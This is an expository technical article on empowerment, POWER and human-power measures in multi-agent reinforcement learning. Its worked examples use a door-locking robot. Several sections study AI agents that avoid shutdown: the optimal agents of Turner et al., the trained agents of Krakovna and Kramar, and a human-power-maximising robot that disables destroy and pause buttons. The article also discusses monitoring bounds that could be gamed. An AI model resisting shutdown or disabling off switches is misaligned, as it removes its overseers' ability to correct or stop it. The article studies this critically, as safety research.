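# Learned Estimates of Empowerment and Power-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

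## What empowerment and power mean when several agents act

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and gets information back from them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed the measure in 2005 as a goal that designers could give artificial creatures without rewriting it for every new body or task. Researchers have since used it to guide simulated robots and game characters, and some now use it to study whether an AI system is gaining control over its surroundings or taking control away from people. Empowerment is simple to understand and quick to calculate for a single agent in a small world. When several agents share a world, each agent's empowerment also depends on what the others do.

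### States, policies and Markov games

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. An *action* is something an agent can do in that state, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in every state. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designer has tied to some result. Training changes the policy to raise the expected total $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, usually makes later rewards count for less.

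A Markov game extends this to several agents. Every agent chooses an action at each step, and the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and all the chosen actions. Each agent has its own policy and may have its own reward. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, model one human $h$ and one robot $r$. They write $P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$ for the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the human does $a_h$ and the robot does $a_r$.

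A toy example illustrates the definitions. A person stands in a hall beside a room and can either stay or try to enter. At the same moment, a robot locks or unlocks the door. The person ends up in the room only if they try to enter and the door is unlocked.

### Empowerment as a channel capacity

The definition needs two quantities from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines. Both rest on entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a foregone conclusion. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

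$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

A channel is a table of probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of each output $y$ for each input $x$. The amount of information that gets through, $I(X;Y)$, depends on how often the sender uses each input. *Channel capacity* is the maximum over all input distributions $p(x)$, $C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$.

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, put an agent in the sender's place. The input is a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n_t$. The output is the reading of the agent's own sensor $n$ steps later, $S_{t+n}$. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

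$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n_t)} I(A^n_t ; S_{t+n}).$$

The maximum is taken over everything the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does, which also makes empowerment a causal quantity. A barometer reading has high mutual information with tomorrow's weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore build the channel from interventions. They set the action from outside, regardless of the agent's habits, and record what follows.

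Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv show that in a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes an agent can reach. An agent that can reliably produce two outcomes and tell them apart therefore has 1 bit of empowerment. The number of actions matters only through the outcomes they lead to. Their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, points out that an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control.

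An agent's empowerment depends on what it can perceive. On an open grid where an agent can step in four directions or wait, it can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box that the agent could push. When the sensor registered the box's position, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now bring about more combinations of its own position and the box's. When the sensor did not register the box, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits. Many later papers replace the sensor with the full state, but empowerment still depends partly on what the researchers choose to include in that state.

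### The door

If the robot always leaves the door unlocked, the person ends up in the hall by staying and in the room by trying the door. Their empowerment is 1 bit, which they reach by choosing each action half of the time. If the robot always locks the door, both actions end in the hall and the person's empowerment is 0 bits.

Now let the robot lock the door half the time, at random, with no sign of it from the hall. Staying still leads to the hall for certain, while trying leads to the room with probability 1/2. If the person tries with probability $p$, they end up in the room with probability $p/2$. The uncertainty about where they end up is then $h(p/2)$, where $h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ is the entropy of a two-way chance. For an observer who knows the person's choice, no uncertainty remains after "stay" and one full bit remains after "try", which averages to $p$. So

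$$I(p) = h(p/2) - p.$$

The slope of this curve is zero where $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1-p/2}{p/2} = 1$, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 4, which gives $p/2 = 1/5$ and $p = 0.4$. The person's empowerment is $h(0.2) - 0.4 = 0.722 - 0.4 \approx 0.322$ bits, reached by trying to enter 40% of the time. An even split would give slightly less, 0.311 bits, because trying is the noisy input and is best used a little less often.

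A door that works half the time gives the person less than half a bit of empowerment, because somebody standing in the hall may have chosen to stay or may have met a locked door. If a lamp first showed the person whether the door was locked, they would have 1 bit when it was unlocked and 0 when it was locked, an average of 0.5. Salge and colleagues give a general form of this result, which is that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers average empowerment.

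The person and the building were the same in every version. Empowerment is a property of the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions, as Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, and the agent's own policy does not enter. The other agent's policy does enter, because from the person's side it is part of the dynamics. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this explicit by averaging the robot's action out of the channel:

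$$p_{\pi_r}(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r).$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the robot's policy, and the person's capacity depends on it. Setting the lock's probability to 0, 1 and 1/2 in this formula gives the three values for the door.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) uses another convention, which treats other agents' actions as interference but does not take their policies as given. Each agent chooses the action probabilities that maximise its own capacity given the interference from the others, and the calculation repeats until no agent can gain by changing (a Nash equilibrium). In the door example, with the person's location as the outcome for both agents, the person tries the door and the robot unlocks it, each about 39% of the time, and each agent has about 0.24 bits of empowerment.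 That is a quarter less than the 0.322 bits calculated for the same door under a different convention, so a multi-agent figure means little unless the reader knows which convention produced it.

### Fixed sequences, reactive policies and actual behaviour

In the 2005 definition, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions before the first step, which engineers call open-loop control. People and most trained programs instead adjust their actions as they go. The closed-loop version lets later actions depend on earlier observations, so the input to the channel becomes a choice among policies. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits this change to Philippe Capdepuy, who replaced mutual information with *directed information*, which adds up, over all steps, how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next observation based on past observations alone.

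The difference need not be small, although Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that it would be in most settings. Suppose the person at the door has two steps, the robot randomly sets the lock again before each one, and "try" means attempting to go through the doorway in either direction, so a second try can take the person back out. Any fixed sequence with at least one try ends in the room half the time, so the capacity stays at 0.322 bits. A person who tries again only if the first attempt failed ends in the room three times out of four and can still guarantee ending in the hall by staying there, which raises the capacity to about 0.558 bits.

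Papers also define the output differently. Klyubin and colleagues use the last sensor reading, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole path of states, and others use a state at a randomly chosen later time. Values in bits are therefore rarely comparable between papers.

All the figures for the door are *potential empowerment*, the most that the person could do from where they stand. *Effective empowerment* is the number of bits that their actual behaviour carries into future states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), which also traces this distinction to Capdepuy, illustrates it with a hiker. On a summit with trails on every side, the hiker has high potential empowerment. Their effective empowerment is high if they take different trails down and their choice of trail can be told from where they arrive. Potential empowerment is the maximum of effective empowerment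 over all behaviours, so effective empowerment can never exceed it.

A low effective empowerment is weak evidence that someone lacks control. With the door unlocked, a person who enters at random half the time has an effective empowerment of 1 bit, one who enters nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and one who always enters has 0. The last person gets what they want every time, but their behaviour has no variation for the outcome to reflect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the related point that when someone pursues a known goal by a deterministic policy, their actions generate no further information.

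### Influence over others, and influence together

*Transfer empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to what another agent later senses or does. In the door example, it is the number of bits, at most, that the robot can transmit to the person's location by choosing whether to lock the door. If the person always tries to enter, the robot alone decides where they end up, and its transfer empowerment is 1 bit. If the person always stays, it is 0. If the person tries to enter at random half the time, it is 0.322 bits, by the earlier calculation with the roles exchanged.

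Shah and colleagues distinguish influencing another agent from giving it options. Their "altruistic" agent picks the action that most raises another agent's empowerment, which they distinguish from maximising its own ability to influence the other's state, or transfer empowerment. In the door example, the altruistic robot leaves the lock open, while a robot that maximised transfer empowerment would do best with a working lock and a person who reliably walks up to the door.

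Some designs use both quantities. *Coupled empowerment maximisation* combines a game companion's own capacity, the player's capacity and a transfer capacity between them. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes it as a drive for either supportive or antagonistic behaviour.

*Joint empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from several agents' combined actions to future states. With the person's location as the outcome, the person and robot together can produce two results, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit. *Summed empowerment*, the total of the agents' separate values, can be higher or lower than joint empowerment. Suppose the robot always unlocks and the person always tries. With the other's policy held fixed, each could decide the outcome alone, so each has 1 bit and the sum is 2 bits. If instead the robot always locks and the person always stays, neither can change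 the outcome alone, so the sum is 0, even though together they could still put the person in the room.

### Power-seeking and the uses of a measure

Not all researchers in this setting use "power" to mean empowerment. Alexander Turner and co-authors use POWER, the average value an agent could obtain from a state if its reward function were drawn at random. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's *human power* aggregates a person's chances of reaching each of many possible goals. On any of these measures, *power-seeking* means moving to states where one has more power. Ji and colleagues describe the purest case, a policy whose reward at every step is the potential empowerment of the current state, and in their example this policy climbs the hill and stays there.

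"Power-seeking" describes where an agent's behaviour leads, and the definition doesn't require a desire for power. Klyubin and colleagues observed in 2005 that a designer could select creatures for high empowerment, and the creatures would act as though they were maximising it without knowing anything about it. A reward for something else can have the same effect. A robot rewarded for keeping a room warm benefits from keeping the door shut, and benefits more if it holds the only key. Turner and co-authors proved that, under symmetry assumptions about the environment and uncertainty about the reward, optimal agents tend to prefer actions that leave many options open. But an agent whose goal lies in a dead end gives up options to reach it.

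Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want a measure of power that can both recognise an AI system that is amassing power and track how much power people keep as AI systems spread through institutions. People can lose control through many small transfers, none of which looks alarming by itself. To detect an AI's gain in power, the AI's actions are treated as the input to the channel, whereas to track how much power people keep, the person's actions are the input and the AI's policy is part of the channel.

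Suppose a software update changes the robot from never locking the door to locking it at random half the time. The person's potential empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.322. If the person never goes in, a log of their movements looks the same before and after the update, and their effective empowerment is 0 throughout. Only potential empowerment reflects the loss, and computing it requires modelling attempts that the person never made. It also does not depend on what is behind the door, so an unlocked broom cupboard and an unlocked fire exit both count for 1 bit. This is a large part of the case for measures such as human power, which start from goals.

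Calculating empowerment exactly requires the probability of every outcome of every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. With five actions, there are 25 two-step sequences and nearly ten million ten-step sequences. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a large world, one would have to model those outcomes and then find the most informative behaviour separately for every reachable state, which the standard exact algorithm cannot do.

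## What has been proved about power-seeking and human power

Empowerment takes too long to compute exactly in a large environment, but a proof can cover every environment with a given structure. Some proofs concern an agent that gains options for itself, and others concern a robot built to protect a person's options. Both kinds of proof replace empowerment with measures defined in terms of goals.

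### Why most rewards favour open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with only one agent. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected discounted total that any policy can collect from state $s$. POWER averages this total over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

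$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns the remaining total into an average per step, so POWER stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to room A, and the right corridor leads to a choice between rooms B and C. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there for good. The reward of every state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The left corridor's POWER is 1/2, because the agent can only go to A, whose reward averages 1/2. The right corridor's POWER is 2/3, because the agent can go to the better of B and C, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. Going right is therefore the power-seeking action.

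Whether an optimal agent goes right depends on its reward function, but a simple swap shows that most reward functions favour going right. If a reward function makes left strictly better, exchanging the rewards of the two corridors, and those of A and B, produces one that makes right strictly better. Going right to B now yields what going left to A used to yield, while going left yields what going right to B used to yield, which was less. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, and some reward functions, such as one that rewards only room C, favour right both before and after the swap.

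Turner and colleagues use "most" in this counting sense. They take a reward function, list every way of reassigning its values to the states, and prove that going right is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as going left. For a very patient agent, only the final room matters, so it goes left only if A has the highest reward of the three rooms. With uniform random rewards, going right is therefore optimal two times out of three.

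The argument works only if the right-hand branch contains a copy of the left-hand one, meaning that relabelling the states turns the left branch into part of the right. Real environments rarely contain exact copies. The condition is easier to meet for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because then only the states where it can remain matter. For such agents, Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions do not make it optimal to end up in any given resting state when several others are within reach. Designers usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can die at once or stay alive and reach thousands of other final configurations. Staying alive is optimal for most reward functions over the game's states, even though few of them resemble the game's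 score.

These theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. They also give every reassignment of rewards the same weight, whereas designers try to write rewards that lead to good behaviour. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that such rewards may be hard to find. POWER itself depends on $\mathcal{D}$. For example, if every reward function in the distribution rewards only room A, the left corridor has the most POWER. The action with more POWER also doesn't always suit most reward functions, because POWER is a mean, which a few very valuable possibilities can raise. An appendix describes an environment where seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

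The theorems' largest gap for settings with several agents is that they cover only one agent's options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers anyone. A robot could gain many options without reducing a person's.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

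In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. With the outcomes split into two sets, they call the procedure *retargetable* if, whenever a setting leads it to favour the first set, $n$ rearrangements of that setting lead it to favour the second, and the rearrangements never produce the same setting twice. The settings that lead it to favour the second set then outnumber those that lead it to favour the first by at least $n$ to 1.

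In their illustration, Pac-Man can end at a ghost, an apple or a cherry. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. The ghost has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so an agent that picks the highest value survives in four of the six. If the procedure instead ignores the values and picks an ending at random, Pac-Man still survives two times out of three. This procedure also satisfies the condition, but one that always picks the ghost does not. Because the theorem counts outcomes, it applies broadly, but we can learn little from it about how hard an agent would work to stay alive.

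In reinforcement learning, the setting is the reward function and the procedure is the whole of training. The question is then whether a designer can reliably change the trained policy's behavior by changing the reward. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will make this easier, which would strengthen the tendency to seek power.

Developers do not choose rewards at random, though, and a trained agent may learn a goal that differs from its training reward. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) start from both facts and define the *training-compatible goal set* as all reward functions under which the agent's action was optimal in every state it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of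 the level" both fit that training. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the trained agent now reaches an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down. The agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but it receives the reward for a state it can return to on every visit. If the agent is patient enough, the discounted number of visits to such a state exceeds 1. A goal that makes shutdown the best action must therefore give shutdown a higher reward than the state the agent could revisit. If those two rewards are swapped, shutdown is no longer best, because the agent can collect the higher reward more than once by staying on. The altered goal fits the training data equally well, because neither state appeared in training. With $n$ states of this kind, there are at least $n$ goals that avoid shutdown for each one that makes it best, so the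 share that avoid shutdown is at least $n/(n+1)$, or 90% with nine such states.

The 90% figure depends on strong assumptions and should not be read as a forecast. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that the goal is drawn uniformly at random from the compatible set, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it saw in training. The uniform draw matters most. Neural networks often treat similar situations alike, so a goal learned in familiar states would probably constrain the rewards of unfamiliar ones, and swapping the rewards of two single states would produce a less likely goal. The proof still shows that good behaviour in training can't by itself rule out shutdown avoidance elsewhere.

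### Human power for one person

To find out whether a person is losing control, one has to measure the person's side. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do this by asking how likely a person would be to reach each of many possible goals. A goal $g$ is a set of states in which it counts as reached. The robot has a model of what person $h$ would do if they pursued $g$, but no belief about which goal they actually have. The person's goal-attainment capability is

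$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal and } s \notin g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The expectation runs over the next state $s'$ when the person pursues $g$ and everyone else, including the robot, follows their own policy. The discount factor $\gamma_h$ makes a goal count for less the longer it takes to reach. Human power then combines all the goals in a set $\mathcal{G}_h$:

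$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}_h} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

A person who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty and without delay has $\log_2 k$ bits, whatever the exponent $\zeta$.

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms. For capability, they require, among other things, that only the probabilities of what happens matter, that an unreachable goal scores 0, and that the value of a state depends on the values of the states that may follow it. A family of formulas meets these conditions, and they pick the simplest, a choice they call pragmatic.

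The axioms on the sum allow fewer formulas. They require that relabeling the goals not change human power, that raising any capability raise it, that each goal contribute independently of the others, and that adding an unreachable goal change nothing. Together, these requirements imply a sum with one term for each goal. Another axiom requires that discounting all capabilities equally never change which of two states ranks higher, so each term must be a power of the capability. The logarithm follows from requiring human power to add up across two unrelated environments.

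The most debatable axiom, a preference for reliability, requires the exponent $\zeta$ to be greater than 1. Under this axiom, human power must rise if a person's chance of achieving an unlikely goal falls and their chance of achieving a likelier one rises by the same amount. Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta = 2$, mainly for symmetry. With $k$ outcomes, a person who decides the outcome alone has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, and at $\zeta = 2$ a person who faces a uniformly random outcome, whatever they do, has $-\log_2 k$ bits.

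In the door example, the robot locks the door half the time at random, and the two goals are ending up in the hall and ending up in the room. Without discounting, the person's capability is 1 for the hall and 1/2 for the room. Human power is $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.585$ bits at $\zeta = 1$ and $\log_2 1.25 \approx 0.322$ bits at $\zeta = 2$. The person's empowerment was also 0.322 bits, but this is a coincidence that depends on the even odds. If the robot locked the door a quarter of the time, human power at $\zeta = 2$ would be 0.644 bits and empowerment would be 0.558 bits.

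An exponent of $\zeta = 2$ can have the odd effect of scoring no choice above an unreliable one. Suppose a person has only two possible goals and can achieve whichever one they want 60% of the time. The sum is $2 \times 0.36 = 0.72$. If the robot permanently fixes one outcome, the sum rises to $1 + 0 = 1$. A choice between two equally reliable options scores below no choice at all unless each works more than about 71% of the time. At $\zeta = 1$, the 60% choice scores higher than the fixed outcome, so a designer who sets $\zeta$ is deciding how much an unreliable choice is worth.

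### What a robot that raises human power would do

Heitzig and Potham also work out how a robot would behave if it favoured actions that raise human power over the long term. They define total human power across several people, but their results on menus, confirmations and off switches require only one person.

A robot that maximised empowerment would offer a person as many options as possible. Human power penalises long menus, because the robot's model of the person includes mistakes. Suppose the person is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick the option they want as any given alternative. With $k$ options, each leading to a different goal, they succeed with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, and human power peaks at

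$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

With $e^{\beta} = 5$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has four options and gives 0.644 bits, compared with 0.474 bits for two options and 0.351 for ten. With four options, the person gets what they want only 62.5% of the time. As people become more accurate, the best menu grows, and at $\zeta = 2$ their success rate on it falls towards one half. This is hard to square with Heitzig and Potham's presentation of the result as a robot that avoids overwhelming people.

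The result on confirmation holds up better. A person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ each time the robot asks. The robot acts only after $k$ matching answers in a row, counting the original order, and starts again if they differ. Each answer takes one step. The person's capability for either goal is

$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\right)}.$$

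With a 10% error rate and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, this gives 0.891 for $k=1$, 0.964 for $k=2$ and 0.958 for $k=3$. The robot therefore makes two requests, one for the order and one for confirmation. The confirmation cuts the chance of carrying out the wrong action from 10% to about 1.2%. A third request would cut it further, but the added delay would outweigh the benefit. The calculation assumes the robot considers only the person's present power.

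The proposition about off switches bears most directly on safety. A person has $y$ bits of human power while the robot is working and only $x$ bits while it is not. The robot controls whether a pause button and a destroy button work. Each working button gives the person one more bit, since they can choose whether to use it. The robot's model includes the probability $p$ that the person would have it paused at any given step and the probability $q$ that they would destroy it. Heitzig and Potham find that for most values the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless $p$, $q$ or the value of its help, $y-x$, is too large. In their numerical example, $x$ is 90, $y$ is 100, the robot's discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, and the risk of destruction isn't negligible. The robot then leaves the pause button working as long as $p$ is below about 1/11.

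That threshold seems too generous. The proof scores each step by a power of the number of bits, $-y^{-a}$, where $a$ is the product of two positive parameters, but the objective in the main text gives $-2^{-ay}$. Repeating the proof with the second expression, the robot prefers a working pause button to none only if

$$p < \frac{1}{\gamma_r}\cdot\frac{2^{a}-1}{2^{a(y-x)}-1}.$$

For $a = 1$ and 10 bits of help, the limit is about one step in a thousand. The robot still tolerates rare pauses, but roughly ninety times fewer.

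People want an off switch mainly in case the robot's model or objective is wrong. The proposition assumes that the robot's help is real, so destroying it does harm the person. An actual robot would have only its own estimate of $y - x$. If the estimate were far too high, the person would need to stop the robot, but the same error would lead it to disable the pause button. Heavy dependence has the same effect even without an error, because the more a person relies on the robot, the smaller the chance of being paused it will tolerate. This robot avoids shutdown to protect the person's power, while Turner and co-authors' optimal agents avoid it to protect their own reward, but in both cases the person can't turn the agent off.

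Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is undesirable, because the robot refuses only when refusal raises human power by their measure. That defence requires the measure and the robot's model to be right, but an off switch is supposed to work even when they are wrong. A capable system should not behave this way, so its designers would have to keep the switch outside its control. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot's model include a small chance of the robot failing or turning against people. They do not work out how this would affect the buttons.

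### From human power up to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect human power to empowerment through an intermediate quantity, *goal revelation*. Let $G$ be the person's goal, which an observer doesn't know, and let $\xi$ be the sequence of states that follows from $s$. Goal revelation is $I(G;\xi \mid s)$, the number of bits that an observer learns about the goal by watching what happens. For $N$ equally likely goals, it can't exceed $\log_2 N$. Their main theorem is the chain

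$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s) \;\le\; I(A_h \to \xi\mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}_h(s).$$

Here $\mathfrak{E}_h$ is the person's empowerment, given the robot's policy. The influence that the person's actual behaviour has on events, measured as directed information, is a form of effective empowerment, so it can't exceed $\mathfrak{E}_h$.

Goal revelation can't exceed realised influence, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. If the person pursues each goal by a fixed rule, the two are equal. Randomness in their behaviour can add influence that carries no information about the goal.

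The floor $B$ comes from a guessing game. An observer sees which goal the events fulfilled and guesses that the person was pursuing it. If no sequence of events can fulfil two goals at once, the guess is right with an average probability of at least $c = 2^{I_h(s)}/N$. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the accuracy of a guess to the information behind it, then gives

$$B = \log_2 N - h(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

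where $h$ is the entropy of a two-way chance. The formula applies while $c$ is at least $1/N$, and in that range more human power means a higher floor. Below it, the floor stays at 0.

Suppose the person at the half-locked door is equally likely to want the hall or the room. Human power at $\zeta = 1$ is $\log_2 1.5$, so $c = 0.75$ and the floor is $1 - h(0.75) \approx 0.189$ bits. The person is equally likely to stay or try the door, so goal revelation and realised influence are both 0.311 bits. Empowerment is 0.322 bits.

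A high value in the chain guarantees nothing about the quantities below it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an example in which a person has three steps and starts in a hub surrounded by four rooms, each of which is a goal. There is also a board with seven switches that are irrelevant to every goal. One robot policy makes the switches respond but blocks the rooms. At each step the person can flip one switch or wait, which makes eight distinguishable choices and $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment over the three steps, but they can't reach any goal. Another policy freezes the switches and opens the rooms. The person can then reach any goal with certainty, but has less empowerment. They can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which makes 13 possible courses of events and $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits.

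| Case (all values in bits) | Floor from human power | Goal revelation | Realised influence | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door always unlocked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Door locked half the time | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.322 |
| Switches respond, rooms blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Rooms open, switches frozen | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would block all four rooms. Adding switches or steps can make the difference arbitrarily large. Leaving the switches out of the state description removes the problem, but knowing which details don't matter already requires some knowledge of people's goals.

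Human power similarly depends on which states count as goals. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider making every state a candidate goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. In this example, each arrangement of the switches would become a goal. The person can reach 64 arrangements in three steps, which gives 6 bits of human power without discounting. With the rooms open, they can reach only the hub and the four rooms, which gives $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. Human power would then also favour the switchboard. The advantage of human power in the original example comes from a goal list that includes the rooms but not the switches.

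Goal revelation has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure whether the person gets what they want. Suppose there are two goals, and an interface delivers the one the person wants 90% of the time and otherwise ends in the same failure for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits and the floor is 0.531. If the controls are then swapped, so that pursuing either goal produces what pursuing the other used to produce, an observer who knows about the swap can still read the person's goal from the outcome, and goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, so both capabilities and the floor fall to 0. A robot that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to prefer the working controls.

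This failure occurs only if the person keeps acting as before. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and return to 90%. Human power reflects the loss only while the robot models the person as not having adapted, so its accuracy depends on how well the robot models human learning.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another lower bound on goal revelation from two figures that can be calculated from interaction logs. $\bar{P}$ is the share of episodes in which the person's goal was fulfilled, and $\bar{K}$ is the average number of goals fulfilled per episode, intended or not. If a person's goals had no effect on events, $\bar{P}$ would equal $\bar{K}/N$, where $N$ is the number of possible goals. The bound grows as $\bar{P}$ moves away from that value. With four equally likely goals, one fulfilled per episode and a $\bar{P}$ of 90%, it is about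 1.37 bits. The bound is also positive when people get what they want less often than chance, so a monitor has to check whether $\bar{P}$ is above or below $\bar{K}/N$. It also needs a record of what each person was trying to do, and that record will miss goals people have given up on. They recommend the bound for monitoring only, because training a system on it would create an incentive to distort the figures.

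According to the paper, Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the derivations and drafted the text under one author's direction, and fresh copies of Claude and Google's Gemini looked for errors. The small cases are simple enough to check by hand, and doing so gives the reported figures for the rooms and switches.

### How often the measures agree

The switchboard and the swapped controls are constructed cases. To test environments that nobody designed to cause trouble, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states, in 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In each state, a simulated person had one step and eight possible actions, each with random probabilities of producing five outcomes. Each outcome was also a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted.

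The chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The uncertainty about the person's goal was 2.32 bits, and most of it remained after watching the outcome. Noise in the environment accounted for 1.687 bits of the remainder, and 0.138 bits came from cases where the same action was best for two different goals.

Empowerment and goal revelation were highest at the same state, out of 50, in 57.8% of the environments. Goal revelation and the floor were highest at the same state in 41.8%, and the floor ranks these states exactly as human power does. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, though the paper compares the 41.8% to a coin flip. The mismatches were also small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation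 was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the test favours agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so nothing like the useless switches could add to empowerment. Every goal matched its own outcome, so no controls were swapped. Adding useless switches or swapped controls can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The simulated person also made no mistakes and had only one step to plan, which removed the errors and delays that human power includes. Even under these conditions, agreement between the rankings of states fell as the environments grew. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

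## Exact calculations in small simulated worlds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues could calculate empowerment at 50,000 random states because each calculation involved only eight actions, five outcomes and one step. In worlds of that size, a computer can find empowerment almost exactly. Adding a few more steps or agents makes the same methods impractical, so exact studies of several agents use small grids.

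### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways an agent could mix its actions. The usual way to find it is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It starts from the table of probabilities $P(s' \mid a)$, which gives the chance of each outcome for each action, and improves a guess at the best mixture in rounds:

1. Give every action a starting probability $p(a)$, usually the same for all.
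2. Compute how often each outcome would occur under that mixture, $q(s') = \sum_a p(a)\,P(s' \mid a)$.
3. Score each action by how distinctive its outcomes are, $D(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\log_2 \frac{P(s' \mid a)}{q(s')}$.
4. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{D(a)}$, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

An action scores 0 if its outcomes occur in the same proportions as under the whole mixture of actions. Actions with distinctive outcomes gain probability, which makes those outcomes more common and lowers the actions' scores, so the scores gradually even out. In the limit, every action still in use has the same score, which equals the empowerment.

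The door that the robot locks half the time shows the first few rounds:

| Round | Chance of trying the door | Score of staying (bits) | Score of trying (bits) | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 46.4% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
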